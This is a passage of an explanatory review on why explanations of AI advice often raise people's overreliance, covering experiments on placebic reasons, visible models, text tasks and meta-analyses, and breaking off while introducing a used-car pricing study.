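# Why AI explanations can increase overreliance, and what cognitive forcing changes

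## How explanations were meant to help people catch AI errors

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when that advice is wrong. It can happen whenever a person uses software's recommendation to make a decision, such as a loan officer reading a credit recommendation or a physician reading a suggested diagnosis. Many researchers expected that people would catch more of the software's mistakes if they could see explanations for its answers. Experiments have mostly not supported this, and in some of them explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice.

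Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on the plate. One photograph, of churros with chocolate, came with a recommended answer. Participants could accept it or give the other answer. To explain the recommendation, the system showed four photographs of plates it had classed as similar. The recommendation was wrong, and participants could have seen from the four plates that the system had mistaken the churros for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

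For the explanation to help here, the participant has to read the reason, find the flaw in it and reject the advice. Reading takes a few seconds, but a participant can answer without looking at the four plates. Finding the flaw means comparing the reason with the case, and it requires knowing what churros look like. A misidentified dish does not prove the answer wrong, because fries and churros may fall on the same side of the fat threshold. So before rejecting the advice, the participant still has to estimate the fat in churros, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with. Participants who worked without any AI got 46% of the plates right on this two-choice question, where random guessing would get about 50%.

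The research field built around this hope is called explainable AI. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) cites DARPA, the US military's research agency, which defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The paper also gives a second motive for the field, that people hesitate to use models they do not understand. These motives can conflict. An explanation that leads people to accept more advice succeeds at increasing adoption, but it helps catch errors only if people accept less of the wrong advice.

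In this literature, an explanation is any reason given with an AI's answer, whether or not it reflects how the system reached that answer. The four plates are an example-based explanation. A feature-based explanation shows which inputs counted for or against an answer. For example, a lending tool might show that steady income counted for an applicant and two missed payments counted against them. A narrative explanation is a rationale in ordinary prose, now usually written by a language model. A reasoning trace is the text that a language model produces before its final answer, which some products display.

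An explanation's form affects how hard it is to check. A reader can check a list of inputs one item at a time, but prose joins its claims into an argument that can read just as smoothly when one of them is false. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), drawing on earlier experiments, describes people given long written explanations as prone to believe whatever sounds plausible without closely checking its accuracy or logic.

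### Measuring reliance

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the four possible outcomes of a decision made with AI advice.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Right decision | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Productive override, if the person's own answer is right |

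Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and following only the correct advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It is one cause of overreliance, but a person can also check a wrong answer carefully, find it convincing and accept it.

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong AI advice that people follow. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, of which 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. In 20 of the 22, the people making the decisions were novices, mostly crowd workers.

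The simple measure also counts people as overrelying when they would have made the same mistake alone. Many experimenters therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, then let them revise it. This gives two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong.

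These rates can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations switched to correct advice more often than people who saw feature-based ones. But they kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation, by an estimated 1.0% to 24.6%.

### Checking the reason or judging the adviser

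Dual-process theory holds that people think either fast, using rules of thumb, or slowly and analytically. Slow thinking takes effort, so people use it sparingly, and rules of thumb usually work well. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this theory to AI advice and argued that designers of explainable AI had assumed people would think slowly about every recommendation. They proposed that people instead form a general view of the adviser's competence and follow or ignore its advice on that basis. If so, the mere presence of a reason would be one more sign of competence, which experimenters can test by giving reasons that have no content.

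If people check the reasons an AI gives, explanations should make them more likely to accept its advice when it is right and less likely when it is wrong. But if they use the explanations to judge the AI itself, they should become more likely to accept its advice in both cases.

A third view is that whether people check an AI's answer depends on how much effort it takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found evidence that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against its benefit, which would mean that they skip checks that take too much effort. This fits with an observation by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, that an explanation would not change the decision of a perfectly rational person who already has the case and the AI's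 answer and knows how both relate to the truth. If that is right, explanations can only help people who fall short of that ideal, for instance by making a check easier. An explanation that takes as much work to check as the original problem does little to help them.

A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick judgment during a decision, for example by making people answer before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues took the idea from medicine and proposed using it to get people to engage with explanations they would otherwise skim.

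Studies usually measure reliance by having people answer first and then showing them the advice, which is itself a cognitive forcing function. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this kind of procedure. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people make many real decisions without first answering on their own. Reliance measured this way may therefore look better than it would in ordinary use.

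### How overreliance and accuracy can rise together

Suppose an AI is right with probability *p*. Adding explanations raises human accuracy by *g* on the cases where the AI is right and lowers it by *h* on the cases where the AI is wrong. The net change in accuracy is

*p·g − (1 − p)·h*

and this is positive when *p* exceeds *h/(g + h)*. If explanations work as their designers hoped, *h* is negative, people improve on both kinds of case, and there is no trade-off to calculate.

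In an invented example, an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Without explanations, people accept 60 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Because they reject the other 12 wrong answers, they decide 60 + 12 = 72 cases correctly. Adding explanations makes all the advice more convincing, so people accept 72 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, and decide 72 + 8 = 80 cases correctly. Here *g* is 0.15 and *h* is 0.20, so the net change is 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. Overreliance rises from 40% to 60%, and accuracy rises by eight points.

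These explanations improve accuracy, but the AI would also get 80 decisions right with nobody reviewing it. People have become slightly worse at telling good advice from bad, as the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong advice has shrunk from 35 points to 30. Schoeffer and colleagues note that, in general, an intervention can improve decisions solely by getting people to accept more recommendations.

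The benefit also depends on the AI's accuracy. In the example, explanations help only if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time (0.20/0.35). If it were right only half the time, the same explanations would lower decision accuracy by 2.5 points. The formula also doesn't account for stakes. The explanations gained 12 correct decisions where the AI was right and lost 4 where it was wrong, so the gain disappears if each of those four mistakes does three times as much damage as each of the 12 mistakes avoided.

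The plate experiment had a similar result. One version showed four example plates, and another listed the ingredients the system had recognised. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with example plates and 48% with ingredient lists. When it was right, they scored 78% and 81%, which was not a significant difference. By the formula, moving from examples to lists lowers overall accuracy by 1.5 points. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the two, even though participants were much worse at catching errors with the lists. By the same arithmetic, the lists would give higher overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time.

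In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But people corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the small gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that explanations help people distinguish correct advice from incorrect.

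How often people accept an AI's advice is a poor guide to how accurate their decisions will be. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who accept two thirds of its advice. They score 100% if they reject only the wrong answers, but 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

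Guo and colleagues use this distinction to resolve an apparent conflict between two findings. People with AI help often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow the AI more. Yet when researchers sort the errors by the usual definition, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should follow it less. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and compare this with the probability for an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They then divide the lost accuracy into the part caused by following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the part caused by following it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Explanations of the kind in the invented example make people follow the AI more often but don't help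 them judge when to follow it.

### Trust and reliance

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than counting how often they follow its right and wrong advice, and many studies of explanations have measured trust this way. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), human-factors research treats trust as an attitude toward an agent under uncertainty and reliance as a behavioural choice. Schoeffer and colleagues add that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a clerk with a long queue may follow a system's advice despite having a low opinion of the system.

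In the plate experiment, participants put more trust in the version of the AI with which they missed more errors. They gave the AI with ingredient lists a trust rating of 3.68 out of 5, against 3.44 for the AI with example plates, and 65% said they trusted the ingredient-list version more. But when Buçinca and colleagues asked other participants to predict the AI's answer, which forces attention onto the explanation, those participants trusted the examples more. A designer who relied on trust ratings would therefore have picked a different explanation depending on the task participants did.

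People's stated attitudes to AI are some evidence of how much they rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, which means stated reliance explains about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students were openly sceptical of AI's competence but relied on it heavily. According to the study, social factors shaped their reliance more than their view of AI's competence did.

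The widest gap between what people do with AI advice and what they say they would do comes from an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with a language model and learned the correct answer after each one. For some students, the model argued for the wrong answer on all of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's initial answer, and 61% of these students switched to the answer it supported. Afterwards, they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

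The 61% is not a rate of overreliance, because on the fifth question the model argued for the right answer with roughly half the students. Jones and colleagues had also picked a question on which each student felt unsure, so some would have switched by chance. Even so, the students had noticed the model's errors, rating how often it said things that were wrong at 5.6 out of 7.

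## Empty explanations and fully visible models

Psychologists tested empty reasons in requests between strangers decades before anyone tested them in software. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter approach 120 people about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. Langer and colleagues called this "placebic" information.

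The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. The table shows the share of people who let the experimenter go first.

| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
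| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script for small favours, agreeing to a request if it comes with any reason, and consider the reason itself only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

The study became famous, often in a version that leaves out the large favours. Even for small favours the evidence is weak, because 93% and 60% represent 14 and 9 people in groups of 15, a difference of five people. In *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) put the standard error of that 33-point gap at 14 points. With small and large favours pooled, 50% of people agreed after the empty reason and 37.5% after no reason, a gap of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The theory also depends on the empty reason working better for small favours than for large ones. Gelman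 estimates that difference at 33 points with a standard error of 19, so the data are too noisy to settle whether the theory is right.

Folkes repeated the photocopier set-up with other reasons in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness* (1985). In a study of 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. If people had only listened for a "because", they would have agreed equally often in both cases. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the original result, though Folkes did not copy the original conditions exactly. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the popular one that any reason will do.

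Irrational Labs, a behavioural-science consultancy, describes a later trial in which teenagers got daily text reminders to wear a motion sensor. Adding a "because" clause made no reliable difference to how long they wore it. But reminding people to do something they have agreed to do is quite different from asking a stranger for a favour.

If the effect is real, it applies to decisions where little is at stake in saying yes. That fits a crowd worker doing practice cases for a small fee better than it fits a physician.

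### Empty and random explanations from software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to software. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended salad for lunch, although salad was her least favorite food and she wanted to avoid it unless avoiding it would affect the result too much.

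Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as a request to enter age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten saw real explanations, which told them what the algorithm would calculate from these details and how certain it was of each recommendation. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones.

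With groups this small, a split of zero against four would arise by chance about 9% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), and Eiband and colleagues described their results without testing them statistically. The scenario also left room for choosing salad, so that choice was not a mistake and the experiment did not measure overreliance. The placebic text was not quite empty either, because one sentence told users that they would get the best result from the recommendation "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Although the reason has no content, three people in that group mentioned the promise of the best result when explaining why they had turned the salad down anyway.

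In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) ran a larger test with random explanations. They asked crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Workers without help were right 51.1% of the time, about what guessing would give. Others saw the prediction of a classifier that was right 87% of the time, and some of these also saw the ten words the classifier weighted most heavily, with darker shading for heavier weights. For another group, Lai and Tan shaded ten words at random. Each version had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews.

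Workers followed the classifier on 78.7% of reviews with real shading and 73.4% with random shading. Both rates were significantly higher than when workers saw the verdict alone, so even meaningless shading raised agreement, though less than real shading did. Workers also followed the classifier more when told it was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, than when told nothing about its accuracy. When Lai and Tan added that this meant 5 right answers out of 10, the extra agreement nearly disappeared.

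These rates measure agreement with a classifier that was far better at the task than the workers, so following it more often was mostly a good idea. Workers who scored at chance on their own also had little way to tell that the shading was random. Oddly, workers shown random shading followed the classifier's correct verdicts significantly more often than its wrong ones, but the difference was not significant for workers shown real shading. Real shading made the classifier more persuasive, but there is no sign that it helped workers spot the classifier's mistakes.

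In other experiments, explanations have not always raised trust. *How Model Accuracy and Explanation Fidelity Influence User Trust* (2019) found that explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any of three classifiers, one very accurate, one middling and one nearly always wrong. Explanations that did not match how the middling classifier worked lowered trust in it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises an experiment by Pias and colleagues in which placebic explanations strongly raised agreement with an AI classifier. But it also cites work by Liu in which placebic explanations raised trust only if people thought a human had given them. If Liu's result holds generally, the photocopier study is a poor guide to how people respond to explanations from software.

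An experiment by Shymanski and colleagues shows that people can be as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. In it, 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. The software showed everyone the right answer after each choice, and gave two of the three groups an explanation as well. A placebic, or empty, explanation might say that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. A useful one said that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to get larger monthly payments. In a later test without help, people who had read useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for placebic explanations and 2.87 for none. The two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the software. The experiment tested learning and gave people no advice to accept or reject, so it bears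 on whether they can tell that an explanation is empty, but not on how much an empty explanation would sway them.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports the same gap between liking explanations and acting on them. Users of a scheduling tool liked its explanations and looked at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of the tool's advice users accepted or how confident they were in their decisions.

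### A model with its workings in view

At the other extreme, a designer can show people the whole model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The simpler version used two features:

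*price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000*

Another version of the model used eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. Some participants saw the formula with the numbers filled in, and others saw only the price it produced. Everyone could see all eight facts, and the two versions gave the same rounded price for all but one of the test apartments. Any difference in what people did therefore came almost entirely from how Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues presented the model.

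The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented a one-bedroom, 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula values at $1,516,000. It values the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000. People who could see the formula had the best chance of catching this overvaluation because they could read how much it adds for each bathroom.

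On ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting what the model would say, but they followed it no more closely than people with a hidden eight-feature model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the formula did worse, staying closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The next table gives this difference in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

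| Version of the experiment | Participants | Extra pull of the inflated price when the formula was visible |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | 0.19 |
| Prices cut to a tenth | 750 | 0.34 |
| Own estimates before seeing the model | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Model's price shown at once, no warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| Model's price shown at once, with a warning about the layout | 403 | 0.00 |

These effects are modest. The 0.19 comes to roughly $37,000 on an apartment that the model priced at about $1.5 million. Having a model could also make people's estimates worse. A one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula put it at $1,190,000. People without a model estimated its price better than people with one, and among those with a model, the ones who could see the formula did worst. On ordinary apartments the model helped, and people would have done even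 better, on average, by adopting its price.

### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, in which a screen full of weights and products takes up attention, so people fail to notice that the apartment is strange. They also suspected anchoring, in which the first answer people see influences their later judgment. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's predicted price before seeing it, and their guess stayed on the screen. People who knew the formula guessed the prediction accurately, which for the strange apartment meant guessing too high a price. People who didn't know it guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

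The last experiment dropped the guessing step to separate these explanations. The difference remained, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot fully account for it. Half of the participants also saw a red message above each odd apartment, with a note about its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and a request to take it into account. The message improved estimates whether or not people could see the formula, and among those who saw the message, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

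That fits overload, but nobody measured where participants were looking or what they noticed. The message could equally have raised doubts in someone who had seen the three bathrooms and trusted the formula anyway. The ordinary apartments are better evidence. If a visible formula made the model look more competent, people should have followed it more closely on those too, but they didn't. In the first two experiments, those who saw all eight weights strayed furthest from the model's price and made the largest errors, as one would expect if the detail confused them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not predicted that pattern, though.

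In the experiment where visibility made no difference, people estimated all 12 prices before they saw the model, which is a form of cognitive forcing. They therefore first looked at every apartment without a formula beside it. Estimating first may have reduced overload, but the evidence is a comparison between separate experiments, and this one also gave people three practice apartments instead of the ten in the earlier two.

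All four experiments used one kind of model and lay participants, and every odd apartment exposed the same weakness in the formula. The results show that seeing the whole model can make a large error harder to catch, but they can't establish how often this would happen with a property valuer who knows at a glance that three bathrooms in 726 square feet is absurd.

### Whether detail makes a system seem more rational

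Detail might also increase reliance by making a system seem to reason well. These studies provide only weak evidence on this, since they measured trust or confidence, not perceived rationality. In the first apartment experiment, people were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. In the second, which differed only in the prices, the difference was not significant.

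Explanations can also lower trust or agreement. In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (2026), full explanations from software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals lowered trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or too complex. Pias and colleagues found that empty explanations raised agreement, but that detailed ones can reduce it. However, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research in which people favour longer and more detailed explanations, so fluent prose or a coherent story may impress people in a way that a table of weights does not.

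Overload and apparent competence should have different effects. Apparent competence should make all of an AI's advice more persuasive, and one short sentence could create it. Overloaded readers should mainly miss whatever is unusual about a case, and miss more of it as the detail grows. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports a pilot study with 121 people whose results overload does not easily explain. The study added only the predicted financial return of each option to an AI's advice on loans, and people tended to follow the advice more, especially when it was wrong. But a predicted loss is also a reason not to lend, so the predicted returns themselves may have persuaded people, rather than any impression that the AI was competent.

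The two causes require different responses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest reducing overload by hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them and by flagging unusual cases automatically. Hiding details would not help with a placebic explanation, which is already short. Eiband and colleagues propose that experimenters compare real explanations with placebic ones and with no explanation, to measure how much of the effect comes from the content.

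## Text tasks where explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers

In most early experiments on explanations, the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In all eight, people who received the AI's advice with explanations did no better than the AI would have done alone. The table shows three of these experiments, including Lai and Tan's on hotel reviews and the plate experiment.

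| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with an explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

### A team that beats both its members

Bansal and colleagues studied whether explanations could help a person and an AI be more accurate together than either is alone, which they call complementary performance. This is difficult when the AI is much better than the person, because the person may get wrong everything the AI gets wrong and so be unable to correct its mistakes.

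Suppose instead that a person and an AI each get 42 of 50 questions right. If they never miss the same question, someone who always chose the correct answer from the two would score 50. Someone who always copied the AI would score 42, the same as if they had ignored it. An explanation can therefore raise people's scores much more by helping them spot the AI's errors than by only making them agree with it more often. But if the person and the AI miss the same eight questions, choosing between their answers can't raise the score above 42.

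To create these conditions, Bansal and colleagues selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some crowd workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative, others did the same for 50 book reviews, and a third group answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American entrance exam that tests logical reasoning. The AI got 84% of the reviews right in both sets, while people in a pilot study got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right. On the LSAT questions, which had four options each, the AI got 65% right and people got 67%. Participants on the review tasks also earned an extra bonus if they scored above 90%, which nobody could do by copying the AI.

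In total 1,626 people took part, about 100 in each version of each task. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with a percentage showing how confident it was. The remaining groups saw the answer, the confidence score and one of these kinds of explanation:

- reasons for the AI's answer only
- reasons for the two likeliest answers
- an adaptive version, which gave reasons for one answer or two depending on the AI's confidence
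- on the review tasks, the same adaptive version with reasons chosen by a person

The feature-based explanations of reviews highlighted the words that had counted most towards the AI's answer. For the human-chosen reasons, one of the researchers picked a short, convincing passage for each side. No software could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers shortened explanations from a preparation book to at most two sentences. The book explained only the correct options, so one of the researchers wrote arguments for the others in the same tone and at the same length. LSAT participants therefore saw a similarly polished argument whether the AI was right or wrong. Because a person had written the argument, it could not show how the AI had gone wrong.

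### Accuracy with and without reasons

People working alone got 82% of the beer reviews right. They got 89% right when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw reasons for the answer. On all three tasks, people with any version of the AI advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly increase accuracy further. The next table gives the p-value for each comparison of overall accuracy. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equally good.

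| Comparison | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the AI's answer vs confidence only | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Reasons for one answer vs two | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive reasons vs confidence only | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Adaptive reasons chosen by a person vs by software | 0.19 | 0.43 | – |

The beer-review experiment was probably large enough to detect a benefit from adding reasons, so its high p-value is unlikely to be due to a small sample. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect that runs from a loss of about 2.5 percentage points to a gain of just over half a point.

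On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, seeing reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Each beer review had only two possible labels, so participants who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Overall scores can hide this loss, because with an AI that is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain on its right answers makes up for a loss of about five points on its wrong ones. The evidence that overreliance rose comes from few questions, though, since the AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 beer reviews and 7 of the 20 LSAT questions.

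Book reviews showed the opposite effect. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw reasons for its answer were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were obvious, and that participants who noticed them learned to rely on the AI less. The screen showed a running accuracy score, and one participant said they stopped taking the AI's advice "after I got 2 incorrect answers". In written accounts, 30% of book participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT. But Bansal and colleagues also attribute the small benefit of AI advice on books to people and the AI making similar errors, which is hard to reconcile with people finding the AI's errors obvious.

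Few participants described using explanations to check the AI. Of those who had seen explanations and whose accounts Bansal and colleagues analysed, 42% mentioned using them, 9% used them to read the review faster and 5% used them to check the AI's reasoning. One of the 5% wrote that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times" and that this had made them cautious. Checking was even rarer on the LSAT, perhaps because its arguments take more effort to check.

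### Giving both sides when the AI is unsure

In a pilot study on the beer reviews, showing reasons for only the AI's answer worked better when the AI was right, while showing reasons for both answers made people less likely to accept its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues designed the adaptive version to try to combine these benefits. When the AI's confidence was above its median, about 89% for both kinds of review, participants saw reasons for its answer only. Below that, they also saw reasons for the other answer. In one example, the AI wrongly labelled a book review positive with 62.7% confidence, so the screen highlighted both the most positive sentence and the most negative one.

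When the AI was unsure, people who saw the adaptive explanations agreed with it less often than people who saw one-sided explanations, which gave reasons only for the AI's answer. On the beer reviews, people did better with adaptive explanations than with one-sided ones when the AI was wrong, and better than with two-sided ones when it was right. These effects were smaller on the other tasks, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve on any task.

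Bansal and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People still had to notice when the AI was wrong with high confidence, and when they doubted a low-confidence answer, they still had to find the right one themselves. The second reason must matter more for the reviews, because in each set seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Missing the one high-confidence mistake could lower a participant's accuracy by only two percentage points.

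The same figures help explain why explanations added so little to a confidence score. A participant who accepted the AI's answer on a beer review whenever its confidence was above the median, and otherwise ignored it, would get 24 of the 25 high-confidence reviews right. If they got 82% of the others right, as people did on the whole set without help, their total would be about 89%, the same as the average for people who saw only the confidence score. Some participants described a rule like this. Of the 90 who mentioned using the confidence score, about a quarter named a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%.

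People liked the reasons chosen or written by a person, even though those reasons did not make their answers more accurate. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive version with human-chosen reasons rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for books, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT.

All of these results come from crowd workers doing short text tasks, and every version with advice showed the AI's answer before people had tried the question. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this caused anchoring, especially on the reviews, where the highlighting was on the text people had to read. The LSAT screen showed the AI's answer in a separate panel, and more participants on that task reported reaching their own answer first.

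### Pooled results

Several researchers have combined the results of many experiments to see whether findings like these hold more widely. They usually compare two groups using Hedges' *g*, the difference in their average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people had to choose among fixed options, the second difference was *g* = −0.27.

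People and AI together beat either alone on average when the people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI with 73% accuracy helped people classify birds and spot fake hotel reviews. People classified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, their accuracy rose from 55% alone to 69% with the AI, but they would have done better by always following the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

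Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well human-AI combinations performed. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to pay less attention to both. But the analysis mostly compares separate experiments, which also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and the results varied so much that it could have missed a benefit in particular settings.

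Experiments that give some people an AI's advice and others the same advice with an explanation are more informative. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) made the first attempt to pool them in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which covered nine articles and found no significant benefit from adding explanations. For the same comparison, Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles with 7,706 participants and found a benefit of 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. On the beer reviews, where individual scores had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points, that benefit would be about half a percentage point.

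Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias from problems such as poor randomisation or selective reporting. The benefit was 0.28 in the experiments at high risk, but 0.05 and not significant in those at low risk. The benefit did not differ significantly among explanations that highlighted the inputs that mattered, those that showed similar examples and those that described what change to the case would have altered the AI's answer.

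In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Only ten included conditions where participants were given the correct answer after each case. People who got explanations without this feedback did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.31). People who got both tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback could plausibly help people learn which explanations go with wrong answers, as some of the book participants may have done.

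None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, however, so the difference may have other causes. Even when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, that doesn't show that explanations helped. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people who saw explanations did better than either alone, but so did people who saw only a confidence score.

All four analyses pool overall performance, so they cannot show whether people caught more of the AI's errors or agreed more often with an AI that is usually right. Either could explain the small benefit Haag found.

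### Explained advice on used cars

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* does separate them. In it, 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars judged whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts supplied the correct answers. Everyone saw advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, which was right on 12 of the 16.

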